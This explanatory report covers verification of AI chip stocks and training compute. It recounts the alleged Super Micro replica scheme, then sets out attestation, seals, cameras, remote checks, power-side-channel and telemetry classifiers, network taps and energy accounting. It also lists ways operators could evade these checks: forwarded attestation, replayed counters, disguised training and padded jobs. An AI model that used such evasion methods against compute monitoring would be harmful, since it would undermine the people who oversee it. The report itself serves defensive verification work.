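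Prosecutors allege that the defendants filled the company's warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas. The manufacturer's compliance team audited one warehouse in August 2025. Before a US Commerce Department inspection that December, defendant Ting-Wei Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them to the replicas and their boxes.

The alleged deception began well before the inspectors arrived. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes claims that a second defendant arranged for a "friendly" auditor, controlled access during audits, and helped produce false leases to make it seem that the buyer had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

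Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Super Micro is not a defendant and has said the men deceived it.

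Inspectors could answer each of these tricks with a different check:

- **Copied labels.** Look for wrinkles, glue marks and mismatched stickers on the box, chassis and parts inside. This helps against careless work, but a skilled forger could pass.
- **Non-working replicas.** Switch on a random sample and run a calculation that needs a real AI chip.
- **False leases.** Call the landlord, visit the data centre and compare its power supply with the number of servers.
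- **A friendly auditor.** Let the regulator choose the auditor and notify the company as late as possible.

Switching on a server is difficult in a warehouse, which may lack the necessary power and cooling. Inspectors could take a few randomly chosen servers to a nearby test bench, travelling with them so that nobody swaps them on the way. For liquid-cooled racks, it may be easier to treat boxed chips as unverified until the operator installs them, and to set a deadline for installation. A company that keeps thousands of expensive chips in boxes for months should have to explain why.

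### Checking identity by attestation

Attestation is a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity or state, made with a secret key stored inside it. A copied sticker can't produce this proof, and neither can an empty metal box. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and attestation as confirmation. The check works as follows:

1. The inspector's laptop sends the chip a new random number, called a nonce.
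2. The chip combines the nonce with measurements of its firmware and settings, and signs the result with its secret key.
3. The inspector checks the signature against a certificate that leads back to the manufacturer.
4. Software compares the measurements with the manufacturer's reference values, to see whether anyone has altered the firmware.
5. The inspector matches the chip's certified identity to the serial number in the declaration, using the manufacturer's records.

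The operator can't replay an old answer because the nonce is new each time. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results its attestation service returns, including the driver and firmware versions and whether the measurements match the reference values.

Attestation disturbs the hardware very little because it doesn't require opening a chassis. NVIDIA runs the check daily or on demand on machines enrolled in its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. The service supports attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, so inspectors would need another way to run the check on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

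A valid answer shows that a genuine chip exists, but not that it is inside the tray in front of the inspector. A replica tray containing a cheap computer could forward the question to the real chip in another country and send back the answer. To check for this, inspectors can choose a smaller sample of trays, disconnect them from outside networks and send the question from a laptop plugged directly into each tray. If 5% of the 2,500 trays were forwarding questions, testing 58 trays this way would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that was.

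Attestation also depends on each chip's key staying secret, because an attacker who extracted it could make another device pose as that chip. And inspectors have to trust the manufacturer, which issues the certificates and supplies the reference values. American export officials can probably accept that, but China might not accept an American company's service as proof of how many chips the United States has.

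### Recording discrepancies

Some chips will be missing for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year. If each repair took a month, about four chips would be away at any time, and a sample of 294 would include at least one of them on roughly one visit in nine.

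Inspectors need to separate missing chips that the operator declared beforehand from those it explains only afterwards. They can check a declared repair against the courier's receipt and the manufacturer's repair record. For any other discrepancy, they should record what they expected, what they found, the time and the operator's explanation. Both sides should sign the entry, even if they disagree about the cause.

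The response should depend on the type of discrepancy. If a genuine tray is two racks from its declared position, correcting the map is probably enough. An unexplained missing chip justifies checking the rest of its rack and drawing a larger sample, if the inspection order allows it. A replica with a copied serial number is evidence of deliberate fraud. Inspectors should stop anyone from removing it, photograph it where it is and ask for authority to search further. If a chip responds but its firmware doesn't match, inspectors may need a laboratory to find out why.

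The final report should list every chip checked, including those that passed. Without that list, an operator could show the same chip at two sites a week apart and nobody would notice. Inspecting nearby sites on the same day makes it harder to move chips between them.

### Preventing damage and downtime

The operator's technicians should do all the handling, while an inspector chooses the tray and watches. The technicians know the equipment, and this arrangement will reduce later disputes about who broke a connector.

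**Static electricity** can destroy a component without leaving a visible mark. A person can build up thousands of volts by walking across a floor, and some electronic parts fail at far less. Anyone who touches the inside of a tray should wear an earthed wrist strap, work on an earthed mat, and put removed parts straight into antistatic bags.

**Liquid cooling** requires technicians to follow the manufacturer's order for shutting down and disconnecting a tray, keep it level, and look for drips at the couplings. After putting the tray back, they should check the leak detectors and coolant flow before running a heavy job.

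Staff should let running jobs stop safely before cutting power to a tray. They first "drain" the tray by telling the scheduling software to send it no new work. Existing jobs then finish or move to other machines. A training run can save a checkpoint, a copy of its progress from which it can restart.

**Spare trays** can replace trays that are being inspected. Lenovo recommends keeping 2% spares, which is 50 for a site with 2,500 trays. Inspectors could then examine 281 trays in six batches without reducing the number in service, if failures had not already used up the spares.

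Multiplying the number of idle chips by the hourly rental price gives an estimate of the cost of each lost hour. Prices vary with the chip and the contract, but at an illustrative $2 to $6 per chip-hour, an idle hour for a 10,000-chip cluster costs $20,000 to $60,000.

Hardware prices give a rough lower figure for the hourly cost of a chip. The Straits Times describes a May 2025 shipment to a company at the Shanghai data centre, priced at $264,108 per unit, which is within the range for servers with Hopper chips. If such a server has eight chips and lasts four years, each chip costs about 94 cents an hour, or about $9,400 an hour for 10,000 chips, excluding electricity, buildings and staff.

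The cost of an inspection depends more on how inspectors organise the work than on the exact price of a chip-hour. At $3 a chip-hour, taking 281 trays out of service for an hour each costs about $3,400 if everything else keeps running. But if all 10,000 chips are working on one training run and there are no spares, pausing the run for ten minutes for each tray would take 47 hours in total and cost $1.4 million. If six pairs of technicians examined the trays during one eight-hour shutdown, the cost would fall to $240,000.

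Inspectors can avoid nearly all of these costs by using attestation on running machines and opening trays only if something looks wrong.

### Checking without a visit

Remote methods can reduce the number of visits and help inspectors decide where to go. These methods differ in cost and in how much information they expose.

| Method | Cost | Intrusion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site visit | Travel and several days of staff time | High; outsiders enter the hall | Accurate only for that day |
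| Video walkthrough | A few hours of staff time | Moderate; the camera shows the site | Staged or artificial video |
| Response-delay check | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers | Low; reveals rough location | Works only on installed, connected chips |
| Fleet Intelligence | Free to the operator | Low to moderate; machine data goes to Nvidia | Covers only enrolled machines |
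| Random return | Shipping, spares and secure storage | Moderate; a chip leaves the site | Disruptive if the sample is large |

In a video walkthrough, a member of the operator's staff carries a camera through the hall while an inspector gives directions. The inspector might ask to see a particular rack, or have the employee hold up a code the inspector has just chosen. Avellar and Grunewald warn that AI can now generate convincing live video, and recommend unpredictable requests and cameras that cryptographically sign their footage. Signed footage still can't show whether a tray is a replica, so the employee should also run an attestation check on camera.

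Response-delay checks work because a signal in ordinary optical fibre travels only about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore in 5 milliseconds, the signal can't have covered more than 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 38 milliseconds.

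A slow answer proves much less, because congestion or a roundabout route can delay a nearby chip's answer. Avellar and Grunewald also describe ways to cheat, such as using private high-speed cables to make a chip seem closer or taking control of the trusted server. Someone who had extracted a chip's key could answer from a different machine in the right country. The method also can't locate chips in transit or in storage, so it would not have detected the warehouse replicas. But if the operator had claimed to have installed the servers, their failure to answer would have been a reason to visit.

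Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, uses a program on each server to send data about that server's GPUs to Nvidia's cloud. The program is read-only, so it can't change the server's settings. The service was optional when Nvidia introduced it in 2025, so smugglers could decline to use it (Jacobs, *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*).

That began to change in November 2026, when Nvidia made the service a condition of official partner status for cloud providers in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November the company said that all non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use the service. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the service covers more than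 100,000 GPUs and that customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

That is still only about one in 200 of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI estimates exist, although this total includes other companies' chips. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for companies that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. An operator could also enrol most of its servers and leave out the ones it plans to sell. Inspectors should therefore compare the service's list with the declared inventory and look first at machines that were never enrolled or recently stopped reporting.

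Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the result. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in autumn 2026 that the company had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments of Nvidia GPUs and "counted every one". In November, the US government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist anyway, citing a significant risk of involvement in diversion. Even an honest count by the seller would not show where the chips went afterwards.

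**Random return requests.** BIS would choose chips at random, by serial number, from a central register and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would check each chip and send it back. Avellar and Grunewald propose lending the owner a replacement and starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

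They argue that the burden would be small because data centres already replace some GPUs each year, but this is true only if BIS asks for very few chips from each site. A site with 10,000 chips replaces about 45 a year at the 0.45% rate. Recalling another 45 would double removals but have only a 36% chance of finding a problem if 100 chips were missing. Recalling 294 would mean removing more than six times the normal number.

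Random returns make more sense across a whole country. If a country had a million chips and 1% were missing, about 300 requests would give a 95% chance of choosing at least one missing chip, and a typical 10,000-chip site would receive only three requests. The method also works better for chips on removable cards than for a GB300, whose GPUs share a board.

A smuggler could sometimes get a chip back before the deadline, since a flight from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur takes less than six hours. But for every request, the smuggler would have to find the right chip, remove it from a working machine and take it through customs. Requiring a courier to collect the chip from its declared address within a few hours would make this much harder.

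The cheapest reliable arrangement is probably to use response-delay checks and Fleet Intelligence continuously, make occasional return requests, and save visits for high-risk sites and unexplained results. Inspectors should still make a few random visits to sites that pass every remote check, or smugglers will learn which signals they need to produce to avoid a visit.

### Keeping a count valid between visits

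A count starts to go out of date when the inspectors leave. For treaty inspections, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests counting the chips once and then installing cameras to ensure that declared chips don't leave. Seals can also help with this. With cameras and seals in place, inspectors can start the next visit from the last count and concentrate on what has changed.

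A tamper-evident seal is a numbered tag or fibre that nobody can remove and replace without leaving a trace. Inspectors put one across the lid of each tray and another where the tray meets the rack, then photograph the seals and record their numbers. The seals must not block airflow, touch coolant lines or stop staff from removing a tray in an emergency.

Sealing whole racks would be quicker than sealing each tray, but frequent repairs would soon make it a nuisance. At the replacement rate above, technicians at a 10,000-chip site would change a GPU almost every week, and they would open other trays to replace drives and network cards. If each tray has its own seals, a GPU repair breaks the seals on one tray and leaves those on the other 17 in the rack intact. The operator should be free to break a seal for a repair if staff record the time, the reason and the serial numbers of the old and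 new parts, and keep the old part until inspectors have seen it or the manufacturer confirms its return.

At the next visit, inspectors check every tray with a broken seal and a random sample of the rest, in case someone has forged a seal. If staff had opened 150 of the 2,500 trays, the inspectors would check those 150 and perhaps 60 others, for a total of about 210, compared with 281 in the first sample.

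Cameras can cover the doors, loading bay and spare-parts room, since any tray that leaves has to pass through one of these. Filming these areas reveals less than filming the racks and needs fewer cameras. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on the other's footage. Each camera should also have its own cryptographic certificate, to show which footage it recorded.

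The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses cameras in tamper-indicating containers to watch nuclear material. These cameras are not on general sale, and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the closest commercial model they found records the time and location. For the most sensitive sites, they suggest adding a laser scanner that detects movement across an invisible boundary, so that an operator would have to deceive two kinds of sensor at once.

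Camera footage can help stop a deception only if someone watches it in time. In the Super Micro case, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and the broker preparing the replicas, but the footage became evidence in a prosecution and did not stop the preparations. On arrival, inspectors could ask for the previous week's footage from the loading bay. To protect the privacy of staff and other tenants, the operator could store the recordings on site in encrypted form, and inspectors could view only the periods around deliveries, broken seals and camera failures.

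After a camera failure, inspectors can avoid a full recount by working out how many trays people could have removed during the gap, checking the seals and drawing a new sample large enough to detect a loss of that size. Checking the seals near the affected door may be enough if the cameras were off for ten minutes, but inspectors should treat the old count as unverified after a weekend without cameras.

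Seals and cameras can't reveal a site that nobody declared. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme partly because, in its early years, it relied on inspecting particular facilities. The agency later began to use a much wider range of information about each country. For AI chips, that would include sales records, customs data, power use and loan filings.

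## Verifying training compute without opening the hardware

Inspectors have to check the operator's account of the work to find out whether a large cluster spent its time training a model or answering queries, because a reliable count can't show this.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into two tasks, confirming that the declared jobs ran as described and confirming that the chips ran no other large jobs. Repeating part of a declared job gives good evidence that it ran, but not about what the chips did while they were supposedly idle. A sensor on a power cable can show that a supposedly idle chip was busy, but not which model it was working on. Inspectors therefore need more than one method.

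### Training records and re-run samples

An operator that trains a large model produces many records anyway. Scheduling software logs which chips each job used and when, and the training program saves regular checkpoints. Inspectors can use these records to check a declared run:

1. The operator lists the code, data, settings and checkpoints, and gives inspectors a hash of each file. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Anyone who changes the file gets a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash alone.
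2. Inspectors choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
3. On separate chips, they load the earlier checkpoint and repeat the training up to the later one.
4. They compare the result with the checkpoint the operator saved. Small differences are normal, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently.

Suppose a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP has 10,000 segments between checkpoints. If 5% of the segments were false, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false segment. Repeating 59 segments would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 17 days on 1,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% utilisation. That is less than 1% of the original computation, but inspectors would still need a sizeable cluster of their own.

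An operator might also invent a record that inspectors can reproduce, without having done the training it describes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists extra checks against this. Inspectors can require the run to start from random weights and use its data in a random order. They can also test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it most recently trained on, as a real one should. Researchers have tested these checks only in limited experiments, and a fixed random order is impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns.

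Re-running samples requires no new equipment in the operator's cluster and doesn't interrupt it, but the operator has to store the checkpoints. It also exposes the operator's most valuable secrets: model weights, data and code. The proposed solution is a small "trusted cluster" that inspectors supply and secure. The operator controls what information leaves the room, which could be as little as "pass" or "fail".

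### Counters built into the chip

To look for undeclared jobs, inspectors need some continuous measure of what the chips are doing. The cheapest source is the chip itself. Nvidia GPUs report power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and similar readings, which an operator can collect without installing any hardware.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether nine of these readings, taken once a second, are enough to recognise training. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, totalling about 117 GPU-hours. The runs included training, inference (using a finished model) and unrelated work such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to separate training from everything else, and it was right 98.2% of the time.

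Over five rounds, the researchers also disguised training runs and taught the classifier to recognise the disguises. In the hardest cases, where the disguise was new to the classifier, it detected 43–87% of the training. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs. The multi-GPU result matters more for large models, which need many chips.

Training is hard to hide because it takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text. The extra computation is needed to calculate how to change the model. An operator can spread this work out or mix it with other jobs, but can't avoid it.

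Taking the readings does not measurably slow the GPU, whereas a detailed profiling tool that other researchers used for a similar purpose added 1,200–5,300% to running time. The readings also contain no model weights, training data or code.

The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the 30-second periods without training. At that rate, a single chip doing permitted work could produce nearly 90 false alarms a day, so inspectors would need to look for longer patterns rather than act on every flag.

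A more serious problem is that the operator's software reads the counters, so a dishonest operator could make up the numbers or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari's results assume that nobody can do this. Preventing it would require protected readings, signed data and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. The method is more useful today for a cloud company that wants to know whether its customers are training models, because the customers usually don't control the software that reads the counters.

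### A sensor on the power cable

An inspector can measure the current flowing into a GPU instead of relying on the operator's software. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. The probe is a flexible loop that picks up the changing magnetic field around a cable, so nobody has to cut the cable or touch the chip.

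The study used 930 five-second recordings, taken at 10 million samples a second, of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training was easiest to recognise by the distinct electrical pattern that appears when the program updates the model's weights.

The researchers made another 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. When they trained the classifier on three disguises and tested it on the fourth, it caught at least 99% of the training in three of the four tests. In the remaining test it caught 48–88%, which an additional check raised to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%, so an operator who used them would need more chips or more time.

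Fitting such a probe does not damage the GPU but may interrupt its operation. The H200 in this experiment is a card with its own power cables, which are normally inside the server, so someone would have to switch off the server and open it once, preferably when the operator installs it or during planned maintenance. In a GB300 rack, a probe on the power supply to a board would probably measure the board's two GPUs and its CPU together.

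### Learning the pattern of permitted work

These classifiers learn from examples of training, so they may struggle with training that looks different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the opposite approach, which needs only examples of permitted work:

1. Record the current while the GPU does its declared work. In this experiment, that meant reading users' prompts, generating text and sitting idle.
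2. Train a detector on those recordings alone.
3. Use separate recordings of declared work to decide how unusual a signal must be before the detector flags it.
4. Monitor the current continuously in five-second windows, and raise an alarm if the detector flags three out of five in a row.

Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current across 62 runs. On the test day, the GPU ran 192 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes. Four were cut short when a recording ended, and the monitor detected all of the other 188. An alarm was already on when 47 of these began. For the remaining 141, the median detection delay was 3.0 seconds.

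There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, and it came while the GPU was idle, as it was for 8.35 of those hours. The GPU did only about 28 minutes of inference. There were no false alarms in that time, but with so little data the true rate during inference could be as high as six an hour.

Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would give inspectors more than 1,100 false alarms an hour at a site with 10,000 chips, which is too many. Inspectors could choose to respond only when many chips raise an alarm at once, which a large training run should cause, but Kimpson did not test this. The experiment used one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of GPT-3.

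An alarm also means only that the GPU did something undeclared. When Kimpson ran undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. An operator may have an innocent explanation, such as an emergency software test, so inspectors should question the operator before making accusations.

### Recording an honest baseline

The baseline, meaning the recordings of permitted work, is the weakest part of this method. A gap in the baseline is at least obvious. When Kimpson left out the recordings of the idle GPU, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle.

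A dishonest baseline is more dangerous. If the operator trains a model while inspectors are recording the baseline, the detector can learn to treat training as normal. It may then miss hidden training while raising no alarms on declared work, so inspectors can't tell from the absence of alarms whether the detector works.

Inspectors should therefore control the recording, for example by running the declared jobs themselves on freshly installed software. They should record every type of declared work on several days. In one of Kimpson's tests, a monitor whose baseline came from about four minutes of a single run flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Afterwards, inspectors should run some training to check that the monitor detects it. Ordinary training is too easy a test by itself, because a monitor that catches it can still miss training that looks more like permitted work.

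Classifiers that learn from examples of training have a similar problem when inspectors take them to a new site. Kimpson tested two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on the new recordings. The version trained on disguised examples mistook all of the declared prompt-reading for training, and the version trained without them completely missed one of the hidden training runs.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
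|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Nine built-in readings, once a second | Current, 10 million times a second | Current, about 200,000 times a second |
| Hardware | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs at once | One H200 | One H200 |
| Data | 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours | 1,610 five-second recordings | 62 runs, 23.4 hours |
| Examples needed | Training and other work | Training and other work | Declared work only |
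| Main result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy | All 188 scored episodes detected |
| Hardest disguise | 43% detected | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra check | Not tested |
| Control of the readings | Operator, without special protection | Inspector | Inspector |

Kimpson's result looks the strongest, but the experiment did not include the type of disguise that lowered detection most in the other two studies, or an operator who adjusts a disguise after studying the detector. Rahman and Tajdari tested such an operator, and their evidence covers far more hardware. Their work may be most useful for showing which patterns are worth measuring with a sensor that the operator can't control.

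### One meter for a whole building

Putting a probe on every GPU would require installing and maintaining millions of devices worldwide. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers a much cheaper option, a single power meter for a whole datacentre, read at least twice a second.

In a typical large training run, all the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange their results. Power use rises during the calculation and falls during the exchange, in a cycle of about one second. This gives the building's power draw a regular rhythm, which software can follow even when the rhythm speeds up or slows down. Inference has no such rhythm, because users' requests start and finish at different times.

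In simulations, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. One of eight disguises was effective and hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the software still detected at least 87% of the runs that used it. In small-scale training tests, this disguise increased the compute needed to get the same result by 93–267%.

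Nobody has yet repeated this at a real data centre. The simulation gave one job 90% of the power used for AI, so a training run that used a small share of a busy site's power would probably be harder to find. Other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm could also cause false alarms. Still, the meter would be a reasonable first thing to install, because it can go on the building's supply, where it reveals little about customers and doesn't affect the servers.

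### Network taps that send out only hashes

Power measurements can't identify a model or show what it was used for. If an agreement restricts particular models or uses, inspectors need evidence from the data itself, and they need a way to get it that doesn't give a foreign government access to all the data passing through the building.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way to do this. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. The system is for rivals such as the United States and China, and works with existing AI chips:

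1. A network tap copies all the data entering and leaving a group of AI servers. It uses a passive splitter, a piece of joined glass fibre that divides the light between two paths.
2. The tap calculates hashes of the data and sends only those to the inspector. The data stays in the building.
3. The operator receives the same hashes and recalculates them to check that the tap isn't leaking anything. It also keeps the original data, or whatever it would need to reproduce the data exactly.
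4. Weeks or months later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to put the matching data into a sealed-off computer system inside its own building.
5. Computers belonging to each side check that the data matches the hashes. They then re-run the job and check whether it was permitted.
6. If both sides' computers reach the same verdict, the system releases it. The inspector learns little more than whether the job passed.

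An operator fails immediately if it can't produce the data or if the data doesn't match the hash. If the re-run gives a different answer, or the two sides' computers disagree, there has to be an investigation, because the cause could be cheating, a software bug or a random hardware error. The parties should agree in advance how to tell these apart.

The random checks deter cheating because the operator can't know, when it runs a job, whether the inspector will choose that job. They also let inspectors recheck old data with better software, so the 2028 version of a test could still catch an operator that fooled the 2026 version.

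The inspector does not have to trust what the AI chips report about themselves. Each side trusts only its own computers, and both can examine the simple optical parts that control where data goes. Cankaya considers it almost impossible to build a complex chip that two rival states would both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding any circuits, by changing the chemistry of its transistors, and that such sabotage is very hard to find even with an electron microscope.

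Cankaya's design still depends on strict physical security. Guards or cameras would have to watch everyone who enters, and sensors would have to check for radio or sound signals that bypass the taps. The operator would also need to store a great deal of data. Cankaya puts the taps on the links between the AI servers and the outside world, which carry much less data than the links between chips. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a tap recording everything on the links between chips could fill a one-terabyte drive in anywhere from a tenth of a second to ten seconds.

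Cankaya published the draft to invite criticism, and some details remain open, such as how much of the outgoing traffic the operator could realistically explain. The target cost is below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. Fitting the splitters would briefly interrupt the connections, so it is best done before a cluster starts work.

### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines technical checks with evidence from people. The paper, by Baker and colleagues, draws on 18 expert interviews and describes six layers of verification. Each layer, if fully developed, could check compliance on its own, so a violator would have to defeat all six.

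| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the models, data and code that each chip used | Attackers may be able to break into the chip |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Covering every link would require redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power and other measurements, combined with re-run samples | Large margins of error |
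| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who choose to report a violation | Employees may be loyal or afraid |
| Interviews | Employees whose answers reveal a violation | Some people lie convincingly |
| Intelligence agencies | Spying, intercepted messages and similar sources | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Only the first layer relies on the AI chip's own security. It could give the most precise information, but the same chip has to do the work and produce the evidence of what was done. Chip companies also have strong reasons to prioritize speed over security, and fixing a hardware flaw could mean replacing millions of chips. The scheme doesn't rely on trusting the chip, because the other five layers would still work if the first one failed.

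The taps and sensors avoid this problem by using separate devices, which can be much simpler than an AI chip. Inspectors can buy these devices from suppliers they trust, although both sides would need to examine them for hidden functions. But the technology is not ready. For instance, researchers don't yet know how to prove from tapped data that a cluster ran only the program its operator declared. Baker and colleagues expect that, until much more research is done, states could get around both the chip-based layer and the separate devices.

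The layers that depend on people could start soonest. Training a leading model involves many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft staff. A government could limit a secret project to a small, carefully chosen team, and this will get easier as AI takes over more of the research. But a large secret run would still need people to build and maintain the data centre.

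### Comparing jobs with chips, hours and energy

Whichever methods they use, inspectors eventually have to check that the declared jobs account for everything the chips did. The basic unit for this check is the chip-hour, which is one chip available for one hour.

A hypothetical site has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Over 90 days, it has 21.6 million chip-hours. The operator says that 5,000 chips spent 1,000 hours training a model, and 4,000 chips spent 2,000 hours answering queries. A few chips were away for repair, and the operator declares the remaining time idle. The power figures below are illustrative and include each chip's share of its server, but not cooling.

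| Declared use | Chip-hours | Average power per chip | Expected energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 5.0 million | 1.0 kW | 5.0 GWh |
| Answering queries | 8.0 million | 0.7 kW | 5.6 GWh |
| Idle | 8.5 million | 0.2 kW | 1.7 GWh |
| Away for repair | 0.1 million | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **21.6 million** | | **12.3 GWh** |

The hours necessarily add up because the operator declared all the remaining hours as idle. At 40% utilisation, the training run comes to 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold of 10²⁵.

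The meter on the servers' power supply shows 14.7 GWh, which is 2.4 GWh too much. There are at least two possible explanations:

- **Undeclared training.** A chip that trains instead of sitting idle uses an extra 0.8 kW. The missing 2.4 GWh would be enough for 3 million chip-hours, or about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- **Busier inference.** If the chips answering queries used 1.0 kW on average instead of 0.7, they would account for exactly the same 2.4 GWh.

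Inspectors can't tell from the total which explanation is right. They should first check that the meter is accurate and excludes the cooling system. They can then re-run a sample of queries and measure the power used, or compare readings from the meters on individual racks.

Suppose the rack meters show that all the extra energy went to racks that were supposed to be idle. The operator has to explain what those chips were doing. If they were helping with the declared training run, the run's total was about 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model is above the EU threshold. If they were running failed experiments, the European Commission's guidelines may allow the operator to leave that compute out of the total. Inspectors would need the job logs and checkpoints to determine what the chips were doing.

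Inspectors should also check whether the declared jobs took longer than necessary. If a re-run showed that the training program could easily reach 55% utilisation, the declared run would have needed only about 3.6 million chip-hours, and the operator would have to account for the other 1.4 million. Network faults or other legitimate problems may explain the gap, but padding a declared job is also an obvious way to hide a secret one.

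### Why a matching energy total proves little

Even if the meter had shown exactly 12.3 GWh, the operator could still have done a lot of undeclared work. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's clock speed, and an outside power meter can't measure any of these separately.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation could fit within an energy total that looks normal:

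hidden operations ≤ [(r_max − r_min) × D + E] / r_hidden

D is the number of declared operations, and r_max and r_min are the most and least energy each one could use. E is the uncertainty about energy used for anything other than computation, such as keeping an idle chip switched on. r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. The first part of the formula is the energy an operator saves if its declared work uses less energy than inspectors have to allow for. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

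Researchers measured the energy used per operation on an A100, an older Nvidia GPU. Declared operations in a 16-bit format each used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a hidden operation could use as little as 0.51. An inspector who knew only the total energy and the declared format could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most work the GPU could have done in that format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. This is a theoretical limit; in real tests, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 times that maximum.

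Inspectors could re-run the declared work to measure how much energy it needs. That would reduce the limit to 0.34, but only if they also knew the chip's clock speed, which nobody can yet monitor reliably without trusting the operator. Without the clock speed, the limit stays at around 1. Adding assumptions about the type of hidden work and the energy used for overheads reduces the limit to 0.059.

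At the example site, the chips could perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. A limit of 0.34 would leave room for 2.6 × 10²⁵ hidden operations, more than twice the EU threshold. Even a limit of 0.059 would leave room for 4.6 × 10²⁴, slightly more than the suspected undeclared training. These figures are rough because results from one A100 may not apply to thousands of newer chips. But they suggest that inspectors should use energy totals to decide what to investigate, not to clear an operator.

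### What inspectors can learn about the past

Taps and sensors provide no evidence about the time before they were installed. If inspectors arrive in December and want to know what a cluster did in March, they have no hashes to check and no recordings of electrical current to analyse. They have to work with whatever the operator kept, such as job logs, checkpoints, customer bills and electricity bills.

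With good records, inspectors can still re-run samples to confirm that a declared training run took place, but they can't show that it was the only one. An operator could have deleted every trace of another run and declared the time as idle. A monthly electricity bill for the whole building would be even weaker evidence than the meter in the example. The chip count still gives an upper limit on compute, if inspectors can establish how many chips were there in March. Otherwise, their best source may be people who worked there at the time.

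Regulators should therefore have the equipment installed and tested before a limit on training takes effect. On the first day, the operator should also provide hashes of all its existing models. Otherwise it could train a new model in secret and later claim it was an old one.

The same problem arises on a smaller scale when equipment fails. During a one-day failure, the example site could perform about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. In two weeks, it could complete a training run above the threshold, and inspectors would need other evidence to rule that out.

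## Deciding when a chip must be opened or destroyed

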